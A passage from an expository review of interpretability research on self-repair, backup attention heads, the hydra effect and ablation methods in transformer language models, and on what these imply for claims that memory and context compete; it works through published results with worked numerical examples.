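# Self-repair and redundancy in language models, and what they mean for claims that memory and context compete

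## How researchers test whether memory and context compete inside a model

A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the regularities that training stored in its weights and from the text of the prompt. Both usually favour the same continuation, which makes it hard to see how the model combines them. Researchers therefore write conflict prompts, in which the two favour different answers. A typical example is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", where training favours Apple and the prompt favours Google. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) built 10,000 prompts on this pattern. They called the answer favoured by training the factual token and the one favoured by the prompt the counterfactual token.

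Another conflict prompt, from a test called Memo Trap, asks for a quote that ends in the word "heavy" and then supplies the opening, "Absence makes the heart grow". A model that follows the instruction continues with "heavy" rather than "fonder", the proverb's usual ending. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran the contest that produced this test and reported in *Inverse Scaling* that most model families of the time did steadily worse on it as model size increased. GPT-4 scored below chance. They attributed the decline to larger models relying more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt.

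An override occurs when a model gives the answer from memory instead of the one from the prompt, or the reverse. GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters, gave the prompt's answer on 96% of the Redefine prompts, while much larger models kept reciting proverbs against instructions.

A popular explanation is that the two answers come from two processes running at the same time. One recalls the trained answer, the other follows the text, usually by copying from it, and one of them determines the model's answer. Ortu and colleagues call this a competition of mechanisms. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, go further and assign the processes to separate parts of the model, which they call memory heads and context heads. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) still contrasts copying with recall in its subtitle, and lists Jin and colleagues' work among the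 methods for steering a model towards context or memory.

Counting how often a model answers from memory or from context cannot settle whether the two compete inside it. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used prompts that state, for example, that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital of Poland. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the test on 31 models. Larger models tended to give the memorised capital more often, as Yu and colleagues had found. But changing only the wording of the question moved the share of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points within a single model (the abstract gives 80). In Pythia-2.8B, adding about 128 tokens of prose on plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of context answers from 29% to 93%. In other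 model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), by contrast, reports that four of five models followed a single conflicting source in the context in roughly 94% to 100% of cases.

In some tests, a model appears to favor context over memory when it never knew the fact. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name who wrote a given book even when nothing in the prompt contradicted the correct answer. Ortu and colleagues and Jin and colleagues guard against this by keeping only facts that the model completes correctly on its own. Even so, how often a model follows the context varies so much with phrasing and filler that it is weak evidence about the model's internal processes. The case for two competing processes rests mainly on experiments that look inside the model.

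### How a transformer builds a prediction

The models in these studies are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers (768 in GPT-2 small), and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. The attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. The MLP layer transforms the vector at each position separately, using many simple units called neurons. Earlier research located much of a model's stored factual knowledge in the MLP layers and found that attention heads carry it to the position where the model uses it.

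Each of these parts reads the vector, computes something, and adds the result to the vector without overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call the running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). At any depth, it equals the initial token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. They also show that an attention layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so it makes sense to treat each head as a separate contributor. A "component" is anything that adds its output to the stream, whether a head, a whole attention layer, an MLP layer or a single neuron.

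Because of this design, whatever a component writes stays in the stream unless a later component cancels it, and every later component can read it.

After the last block, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a logit, a raw score that the model converts into a probability. The relative probabilities of two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits. If Google's logit exceeds Apple's by 1, Google is about 2.7 times as probable.

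Because the final vector is a sum, each logit is a sum as well. Write c₁, c₂ and so on for the outputs of the components at the last position, and w for the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to Apple. With the rescaling factor held at its value in that run,

logit(Apple) = w·c₁ + w·c₂ + … + w·cₙ + a constant.

Each term is one component's contribution to Apple. The same calculation with Google's row gives that component's contribution to Google, and the difference between the two shows which answer the component contributes to more.

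This way of reading components grew out of the logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens applies the final unembedding step to the residual stream partway through the model, to see which tokens already score highest. Nostalgebraist warned that it shows only part of what the model is computing, and the same limit applies to reading single components. A head may write something that corresponds to no output token and matters only because a later component uses it.

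### Three ways to remove a component

Unembedding a head's output shows what the head writes. To find out what depends on that output, researchers use ablation. They run the model again with some other value in place of the head's output and measure the change. The three common versions of ablation differ in what they substitute.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on a different prompt. In the iPhone example, a head's output might be replaced with its output on a sentence about a football player.

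The choice affects the result. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may never have received anything like it during training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as the more aggressive option because zeroing even an irrelevant head can push later, relevant components outside their normal range of inputs. Mean ablation is gentler and keeps whatever the head writes on every prompt. Resample ablation gives later components a realistic input, but the donor prompt adds its own content, which makes the results noisy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) used 15 alternative prompts in *The Hydra Effect* to reduce that noise.

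*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) treats all three as members of one family and proposes a fourth, which substitutes the constant that damages the model's performance least. This is meant to make the measured loss come from the missing information, with as little as possible caused by the substitute.

Studies of conflict prompts also use a stronger intervention than any of these. Yu and colleagues multiply a head's value vectors by a chosen factor, which is −0.7 in their most successful case. The negative factor reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, so the head works against the answer it used to support.

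### Direct effect and total effect

Ablating the same head can give two quite different results, depending on whether the experimenter lets the rest of the model respond. Suppose Apple's logit is 12.0 and Google's is 11.7, and one head contributes 0.5 to Apple's logit and nothing to Google's. The experimenter replaces the head's output with a substitute that contributes nothing to either logit.

| Run | Apple | Google | Answer |
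|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 12.0 | 11.7 | Apple |
| Head ablated, all other components held fixed | 11.5 | 11.7 | Google |
| Head ablated, later components free to respond | 11.8 | 11.7 | Apple |

The head's direct effect is what the head itself writes to the token's logit with every other component held fixed, here 0.5. The total effect is the full change in the logit once later components have responded, here a fall of 0.2. The missing 0.3 is self-repair, the part of the direct effect that later changes in the model make up for. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, whose worked example supplies the 0.5, the 0.2 and the 0.3, define it as

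self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Researchers estimate the direct effect by unembedding the head's output, and the total effect by ablating the head and letting the model run. McGrath and colleagues derive both from the standard definitions of causal inference. They note that one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since ablation removes the head's own contribution and may also break whatever relied on it. Sometimes the total effect is far larger. An early layer may contribute almost nothing directly to any answer and still be essential, because later layers build on its output. In the table, however, the total effect is smaller. An experimenter who looked only at the final answer would see Apple before and after the ablation, and might well conclude that the head did not matter.

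### From an ablation to a rival process

The usual argument for two competing processes runs roughly as follows.

1. Collect conflict prompts on which the model gives the trained answer, and others on which it gives the prompt's answer.
2. Score each attention head by how strongly it favours one answer over the other.
3. Remove the heads that favour one answer, or scale their outputs, and run the model again.
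4. Observe that the other answer now appears more often.
5. Conclude that those heads carried a distinct process, which had been competing with the one that remains.

Jin and colleagues offer perhaps the clearest case. To score a head, they swap in the output it gives when a placeholder replaces the false capital in the prompt, and they freeze all the other heads. They then rank the heads, prune a small percentage by setting them to zero, and run the model with nothing frozen. Averaged over eight models, removing heads that worked against memory raised the share of memorised answers on the capital-city prompts from 49.7% to 93.7%. Removing heads that worked against context raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of head may play mutually exclusive roles. The scoring step freezes the other heads, so it measures something close to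 a direct effect, while the pruning step measures a total effect.

Yu and colleagues obtained a similar result by scaling the output of a single attention head in Pythia-1.4B by −0.7. This raised the share of answers taken from the context from 26% to about 86% and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The same intervention failed on facts from other domains, and the head's weights were found to promote geographical words. Yu and colleagues concluded that the head carries one field of knowledge, and did not claim that it controls memory in general.

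These large effects establish that intervening on the chosen heads can strongly affect the answer. Step 5 also requires, among other things, that the heads belong to the process in question and are not simply parts that many tasks need. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this for larger sets of components. Across six tasks and five models, they identified the heads and MLP layers that mattered most for each task, then zeroed them. Removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under a second. Their sets consisted largely of MLP layers, so the result does not carry over directly to a handful of attention heads, but it does show that a component can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their heads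 may have other functions too. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, reject the premise that heads have exclusive roles.

Step 5 also assumes that removing the heads leaves the rest of the model unchanged. If it does, the change in the logits measures what those heads contributed, and the remaining components were already supporting the new answer just as strongly before the ablation. But later components read the stream that the ablated heads wrote to, so their outputs can change when those heads are removed. In the hydra effect, for example, a later attention layer contributes more after an earlier one is ablated.

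Self-repair would distort the argument in more than one way. In the simplest case, shown in the table, a head that contributes a good deal to the trained answer looks unimportant because other components compensate when it is removed, so the experimenter leaves it out of the supposed memory process. If removing a head does flip the answer, the result is harder to dismiss, since it happened despite any repair, but it can still be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose that removing a memory head changes the answer from Apple to Google. The context heads may have been writing Google at full strength all along and now face no opposition, as the competition account requires. Or they may have written it weakly until the signal for Apple faded from the stream, in which case their strength depended on the process they were supposed to be competing with. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter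 has to compare what the context heads wrote before and after the ablation.

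## Backup heads that take over when others are removed

The best-documented case of heads changing their output after an ablation comes from indirect object identification, a task in which memory and context do not conflict. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Both names are in the prompt, and the model has to choose the one that the second clause does not repeat. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences with random names, places and objects. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of them, and its margin, the right name's logit minus the wrong name's, averaged 3.56.

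Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Their circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Layers and heads are usually numbered from zero, and 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

| Class | Heads |
|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 |
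| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 |

### From a repeated name to an answer

The circuit first detects that John occurs twice. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first one and write its position into the residual stream. Induction heads also detect the repetition, but they rely on previous-token heads, which mark the word after the first "John" as having followed that name. At the second "John", the induction heads attend to the marked word. Induction heads are best known for continuing repeated sequences. After seeing A followed by B, they predict B when A returns. Here their output points to the first "John" and indicates that the name is a duplicate.

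The S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the last position of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. An attention head selects what to attend to by comparing a query vector from the current position with a key vector at each earlier position. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries so that those heads attend less to John. They transmit two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated these signals by substituting outputs from altered sentences, and found that the position signal matters more. Inverting both signals made the model favour John by 3.16.

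The name movers then attend to the names in the prompt and copy them. They mostly copy Mary, because attention to John is inhibited. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five resulting tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

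Heads 10.7 and 11.10 attend to the same names and lower their logits. Wang and colleagues guessed that these negative name movers hedge the prediction against confident mistakes. Researchers later classified 10.7 as a copy suppression head, which lowers the logit of a token in the prompt that earlier components already predict.

Similar circuits exist in other models. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, reproduced the circuit in GPT-2 medium, except that its negative mover, head 19.1, attends only to the second "John" and so helps the right answer. This was the most important single head for the margin. They also found that about 78% of the circuit's most important heads serve a seemingly unrelated task, naming the colour of an object from a list in the prompt. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit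 Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. Name movers appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later gained or lost the role, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

### How the backups came to light

Wang and colleagues found the name movers with path patching. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, held all the other attention heads at their original outputs, and recorded the change in the margin. The MLP layers could still respond to the replacement, so the result closely approximates the head's direct effect but doesn't isolate it.

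Since every class in the circuit had several members, the researchers checked whether they had missed any name movers. They removed heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 together by mean ablation, and the margin fell by only 5%. Path patching in the damaged model showed that other heads had changed. Some that had barely contributed to the margin were now its main contributors. The negative name movers had weakened, and head 10.7 now raised the margin.

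The eight backup name movers are the heads that had an effect above 2% after the removal and belonged to no other class. Wang and colleagues call this selection arbitrary, and the heads do not all behave alike. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both, while 11.2 attends more to John. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John". In the main text, Wang and colleagues describe it as copying that name, but in an appendix they describe it as writing negatively. They suggested that the compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

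The backups also exposed a weakness in faithfulness, the obvious test of a circuit, which ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how well what remains does the task. The 26-head circuit kept 87% of the margin. A smaller circuit with no backups and no negative name movers came even closer to the full model, because the backups do little as long as the name movers work.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a second test, completeness. They remove the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compare the two margins. If the circuit lacks the backups, removing the name movers breaks the circuit but hardly affects the model. They illustrate this with a model that runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them, which philosophers call causal overdetermination. Even the 26-head circuit failed the hardest version of the test, a search for the sets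 of heads whose removal makes the two margins differ most. The difference reached 3.09, so the circuit still omits something that the model uses.

### What the backups contribute

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, using zero ablation and their own prompts, on which the intact model has a margin of 2.57. The table shows how much the margin falls when the name movers, the backups or both are removed, alongside the loss predicted by adding up the losses from removing each head alone.

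| Heads removed | Sum of single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing either group alone does little harm. Removing both causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the eleven single-head losses and 2.2 times the sum of the two group losses. For a random set of the same size, the losses roughly add up. Even with all eleven heads removed, about half of the margin remains, so other components must also be able to support the right answer.

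Gong and colleagues also calculated how much each group of heads contributes directly to the margin. In the intact model, the name movers contributed 2.52, the backups 0.57 and the other 133 heads −0.77. After the name movers were removed, the backups contributed 1.68 and the other heads 0.39. The name movers had a direct effect of 2.52 but a total effect of only 0.28, so self-repair made up for nearly nine-tenths of the loss. The backups accounted for only about half of this repair, since their contribution rose by 1.11 while that of the other 133 heads, which include the weakening negative name movers, rose by slightly more, 1.17.

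In the intact model, head 10.6 already attends to Mary from the last position, with a weight of 0.29, but it adds only 0.07 to the margin. After the name movers are removed, it adds 0.21, while a randomly chosen comparison head stays at about 0.01. An experimenter who ablated 10.6 in the intact model would have little reason to notice it. Researchers disagree about whether such heads are dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that most of the compensating heads already work against the name movers in the intact model, although 10.6 showed no measurable response in their test.

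The backup heads respond gradually to the loss of name movers. On average, ablating one backup removes 0.05 of the margin in the intact model, 0.06 after one name mover is removed, 0.08 after two and 0.10 after all three. Scaling the name movers down in steps, instead of removing them, produced a similarly smooth rise in this effect.

### Finding a backup by removing what it backs up

A search that ablates one head at a time will tend to miss heads like 10.6. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, ablates each head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of heads that they call the primary set. Here the primary set consists of the three name movers. A candidate head's score is

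score = size of its ablation effect with the primary set removed − size of its ablation effect in the intact model.

A backup should score high because its removal matters much more in the damaged model. A head that is irrelevant, or that matters equally in the damaged and intact models, scores about zero. The size of an effect is measured over the whole vocabulary, without specifying that Mary is the right answer. For each token, Gong and colleagues take the change in its logit, subtract the average change, and square the result. They then average the squares over all tokens. Both averages weight each token by its probability in the intact model. They subtract the average change because raising all logits equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

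To show why the second ablation is needed, they construct a small model in which a backup and an irrelevant head look identical. Its output is

logits = base + [q + (1 − q)·b]·w,

where w is a pattern of logits that favours the right answer, q is 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal, and b is the backup's activity, normally 1 and 0 after ablation. An irrelevant head also has an activity of 1 but does not appear in the formula.

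While q is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever the value of b. Ablating either the backup or the irrelevant head changes nothing, and small changes in either head's activity don't affect the output, so both gradients are zero. Any score based only on a head's activity, its gradient and its single ablation in the intact model must therefore rate the two heads equally. When q is 0, the bracket equals b, so the backup supplies all of w. Ablating the backup then removes w entirely, whereas ablating the irrelevant head still does nothing.

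The proof does not cover every kind of evidence from an intact model. Gong and colleagues could pick out the known backups quite well by how strongly each head attends to Mary from the last position. This method requires some idea of what a name mover does, but no ablation.

A second proof identifies what the score responds to. Take one primary component s and one candidate u, and let d(s), d(u) and d(s,u) be the changes in the logits from ablating s, u or both. Their interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave unexplained:

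I(s,u) = d(s,u) − d(s) − d(u).

After ablating s, the further effect of ablating u is d(s,u) − d(s), which equals d(u) + I(s,u), so ablating s changes u's effect by exactly the interaction I(s,u). If the primary set has more components, the change is the sum of all interactions that involve u and at least one of them, including interactions among three or more components.

If we take s to be the name movers and u the backups, the losses in the table give an interaction of 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Removing the backups causes a loss of 0.30 in the intact model and 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.02 once the name movers are gone. The interaction is the same whichever group is removed first, so an experimenter cannot use it to tell which group is primary and which is the backup.

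### How well the method works

Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads outside the primary set and measured the chance that a randomly chosen one of the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing would score 0.5. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best of the standard scores that use only the intact model, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after the removal, without subtracting the effects in the intact model, gave 0.758. Applying the same subtraction to the gradient-based estimate raised its score to 0.938, which suggests that comparing the model before and after the removal matters more than how one measures the effect.

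The advantage over the intact model is smaller than it appears from these figures. Without any ablation, ranking heads by their attention to Mary scored 0.96, and ranking them by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers scored 0.93. A high score also leaves room for errors at the top of the list, and only four of the eight known backups were among the method's first eight choices.

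The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers. To address this, Gong and colleagues built another reference set from the intact model alone, choosing heads that attend to and copy names but contribute little. Three of its five heads are known backups, and the other two are 11.1 and 11.6. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set, and ordinary single-head ablation scored 0.444.

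A more persuasive control tests whether the backups respond to any disturbance, such as the removal of any three heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. When these trios replaced the name movers as the primary set, the method scored about 0.40 at recovering the backups, slightly worse than guessing, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

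Freezing the backups tests whether that response sustains the answer. After removing the name movers, Gong and colleagues held the known backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.57, only about half of the 1.11 by which the backups' direct contribution had risen, so later components or the final rescaling must have absorbed the rest. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with wide variation.

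However, a set of heads that causes a larger loss when frozen is not necessarily a better set of backups. Freezing the heads that the gradient-based estimate ranked highest caused a loss of 1.36, though none of them is a known backup. Ranking heads by the change in their direct contribution produced a set that caused a loss of 1.62 and repeatedly included head 10.7, a negative name mover.

The completeness test is similarly ambiguous. Adding the method's top eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced the gap between circuit and model from 0.47 to 0.24. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal reduced it to 0.18, although just one of the top eight heads in that ranking was a known backup.

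### Results beyond the original circuit

Evidence from other tasks and models is weaker, partly because only this task in GPT-2 small has a documented list of backups. Gong and colleagues first removed four kinds of heads in turn from GPT-2 small, including induction heads and S-inhibition heads. They froze each remaining head to measure how much it contributed to the repair, and compared the results with the method's scores on separate prompts. The two agreed in direction in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

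They then tested eight models from other families, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. In each, they took the four strongest induction heads as the primary set and removed them together with the ten heads that the method ranked highest. In all eight models, this harmed the ability to continue repeated sequences more than removing ten random heads instead. The ratio of the damage ranged from 1.9 in Pythia-160M to 22.5 in Qwen2.5-7B.

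Averaged over model families, it was 6.7, but the gradient-based estimate from the intact model did slightly better, at 6.9. In five of the eight models, removing the chosen heads did more damage than removing the next-strongest induction heads. These experiments show that the method finds heads that matter for the task, but not that those heads were dormant or that finding them requires removing the primary set.

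The most serious limit for other uses is that the analyst must supply the primary set. In GPT-2 small, an incomplete set did no harm, and a single name mover was enough to reach a score of 0.94. But adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the score to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. An analyst looking for backups to a memory process would have to start with a list of memory heads, and it is still in question whether those heads belong to one process.

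## How layers and heads across a model make up for a loss

Researchers found the backup name movers in one small model performing one artificial task. McGrath and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of compensation, using factual recall, one of the two rival processes in the competition account. They gave a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. A typical prompt is "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "baseball".

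For each prompt, they ran the intact model and recorded the direct effect of every attention and MLP layer on the logit of the top-ranked token. They then ablated one layer at the last position, replacing its output with its output on other prompts, and recorded the direct effects again. They repeated this for every layer to see which later layers' direct effects changed after each ablation.

In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed substantially more to the answer than it had in the intact model, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads to replace those it lost. Many of the later MLP layers, which lowered the logit of the leading token in the intact model, lowered it less after the ablation.

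### Adding up the response

To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues sum the changes in direct effect over everything downstream of the ablated layer. If ΔDE is a layer's direct effect in the ablated run minus its direct effect in the intact run, the compensatory effect of ablating attention layer m is

CE(m) = sum of ΔDE over attention layers after m + sum of ΔDE over MLP layers from m onwards.

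The second sum starts at m itself because the MLP layer in a block comes after the attention layer.

Suppose an attention layer contributes 2.0 to the logit for "baseball". After its removal, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.3 to 1.1, and the late MLP layers' total contribution rises from −1.5 to −0.9. The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by 0.6 instead of 2.0. This calculation treats an increase in a positive contribution the same way as a reduction in a negative one.

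McGrath and colleagues separate these two cases with a toy model. An earlier component writes x, which normally equals the input u, and a later component adds some function f, so the output is y = x + f(x,u). They ask which functions would leave y unchanged when an experimenter sets x to zero, and give two answers:

- Erasure: f = −x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise.

With u = 2, the toy model behaves as follows.

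| Case | Earlier component | Later component | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, intact | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Erasure, earlier component ablated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair, intact | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-repair, earlier component ablated | 0 | 2 | 2 |

In both cases, the ablation has no total effect and the later component's contribution rises by 2, so both count as self-repair by Rushing and Nanda's broader definition. But under erasure, the earlier component's signal never reached the output before the ablation, whereas in the other case it did, and the later component then replaced it. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter needs to know what the later component wrote in the intact model.

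The Counterfact prompts in this study contained no false statements, so nothing in them contradicted the trained answer, but late MLP layers still lowered its logit. A component that lowers the factual token's logit in a conflict prompt may be performing the same erasure, and need not be part of a process that follows the context.

### What the Chinchilla model restored

Later layers compensated most when a middle layer was ablated, restoring about 70% of the lost logit. For every ablated layer past the 13th, the compensation was on average smaller than the loss.

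The response was most predictable at layer 23, where the size of the ablated layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the downstream response across prompts. This figure measures how consistently the response tracked the direct effect, not how much of the loss the model recovered. If the response always made up exactly a tenth of the loss, the direct effect would explain all of the variance.

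McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92% to the hydra effect, but their own breakdown suggests a different cause. When they ablated earlier attention layers, later attention layers accounted for much more of the response. By layer 22 the MLP layers predicted it better, and at layer 23 they supplied almost all of it. The most regular compensation in the study therefore came mainly from MLP layers erasing less, and attention layers taking over contributed little.

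The measure is less informative for early layers, which have almost no direct effect to compensate for, and for very late layers, which have few layers after them that could respond. The study also does not establish whether a compensating attention layer restores only the missing logit or also the other information that the ablated layer supplied to later components.

### Single heads on ordinary text

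Rushing and Nanda suspected that some of the irregularity in the earlier results might come from removing every head in an attention layer at once, a drastic intervention, so they ablated one head at a time. They also used ordinary text from The Pile, a large training corpus, instead of factual prompts. They ran a million tokens for the Pythia and smaller GPT-2 models and fewer for others such as Llama-7B. For every token, they measured the head's direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the logit again. Self-repair is the lost direct effect minus the fall in the logit.

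Because most heads do little on most tokens, the analysis focused on the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest. Many heads in the later layers of every model tested showed self-repair on these tokens.

Rushing and Nanda call the repair imperfect because removing a head still lowers the correct token's logit on average. This is partly reassuring for researchers who search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers may still find them even if repair hides a large proportion of their effect. They are more likely to miss borderline components, particularly if some receive much more repair than others.

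They call self-repair noisy because it varies widely from token to token. In Pythia-410M, heads 22.11 and 20.6 both show self-repair on average, but on individual tokens the model may restore almost nothing or far more than it lost. Head 20.14 often has a large direct effect, but that effect hardly predicts how the logit changes after ablation. Ablating single heads did not remove the irregularity, and no rule such as "later components restore 70%" fits the data.

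Sometimes the repair exceeds the loss, which Rushing and Nanda call overcorrection. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and removing the head raises that logit by 0.1, self-repair is 0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.6. An experimenter who saw only the final logit would conclude that the head had been working against the answer, even though its direct effect supported it. Self-repair is sometimes negative, because the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the extra loss as damage to later components that relied on the head.

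### Repair by rescaling

Some of the repaired heads are in the last layer of Pythia-1B. This model computes each block's attention and MLP layers in parallel from the same input, so no attention or MLP layer comes after a last-layer head. Only the final rescaling should be able to compensate for removing one of these heads.

Before unembedding, the model divides the residual stream vector by a scale factor proportional to the vector's length. This step is called LayerNorm, or RMSNorm in a simpler version. Researchers usually hold the scale factor fixed when they calculate direct effects, but Rushing and Nanda showed that letting it change is enough to produce self-repair.

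Write r for the final residual stream, S for its scale factor and w for the right token's row of the unembedding matrix, and leave aside any constants that the model adds afterwards. The intact logit is w·r / S. Ablating a last-layer head changes the stream by Δh and the scale factor to S′, so

new logit = w·(r + Δh) / S′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE),

where ΔDE = w·Δh / S is the change in the head's direct effect, measured at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

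change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

If the ablation shortens the vector, S′ is smaller than S, so S/S′ is above 1. The first term then amplifies the whole existing logit. The second term amplifies the loss too, but the loss is usually much smaller than the logit.

With an existing logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 and a direct loss of 0.5, the first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. A ratio of about 1.035 would cancel it entirely. Rushing and Nanda found that zero-ablating a last-layer head can shorten the stream by around 5%, a ratio of about 1.053. In this example, that would raise the logit by 0.26, so rescaling alone would more than make up for the loss.

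When a head strongly promotes the right token, other components are probably promoting it too, so the head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output therefore tends to shorten the stream, and replacing it with the head's output from an unrelated text rarely lengthens the stream again. Rushing and Nanda checked this on head 11.2 of Pythia-160M, using the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The stream became shorter on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

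Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same ratio, so it cannot change which token ranks first, and it changes the gap between two tokens only in proportion to that gap. At a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 grows by 0.2, while the gap of 0.3 between Apple (12.0) and Google (11.7) in the iPhone example grows by only 0.006. Rescaling can therefore hide much of a memory head's effect on Apple's logit while barely changing the gap between Apple and Google. Studies of conflict prompts largely avoid this form of self-repair if they measure the difference between the two answers' logits, but not if they track only one answer's logit.

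### How much of the repair is rescaling

Rushing and Nanda divide self-repair into changes in later heads, changes in later MLP layers, and a remainder they attribute to normalisation. They estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. The estimate is rough, as they say. It covers only the tokens on which each head had its largest effect, and they cap the percentage for each token between 0 and 100 because the uncapped values are too extreme to average. They note that the figure could partly mean that normalisation outweighs the direct effect in about 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect.

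Later work confirms that the scale factor affects measurements of single heads. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated the direct effects of GPT-2 small's heads twice, once with the scale factor fixed and once with it recalculated after subtracting the head's output. The two sets of values differed by 49% of the average effect. Baroni and colleagues then replaced normalisation with a fixed scaling and fine-tuned the model to work with this change, which slightly reduced its accuracy. The difference was zero in the resulting model. They did not measure self-repair, but their models could be used to study it without the rescaling effect.

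Two studies from 2026 find a much smaller role for normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, returned to the task of choosing between Mary and John. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and accounted for the change in the margin as

fall in margin = contribution removed − suppression released − net response of other components − change due to normalisation.

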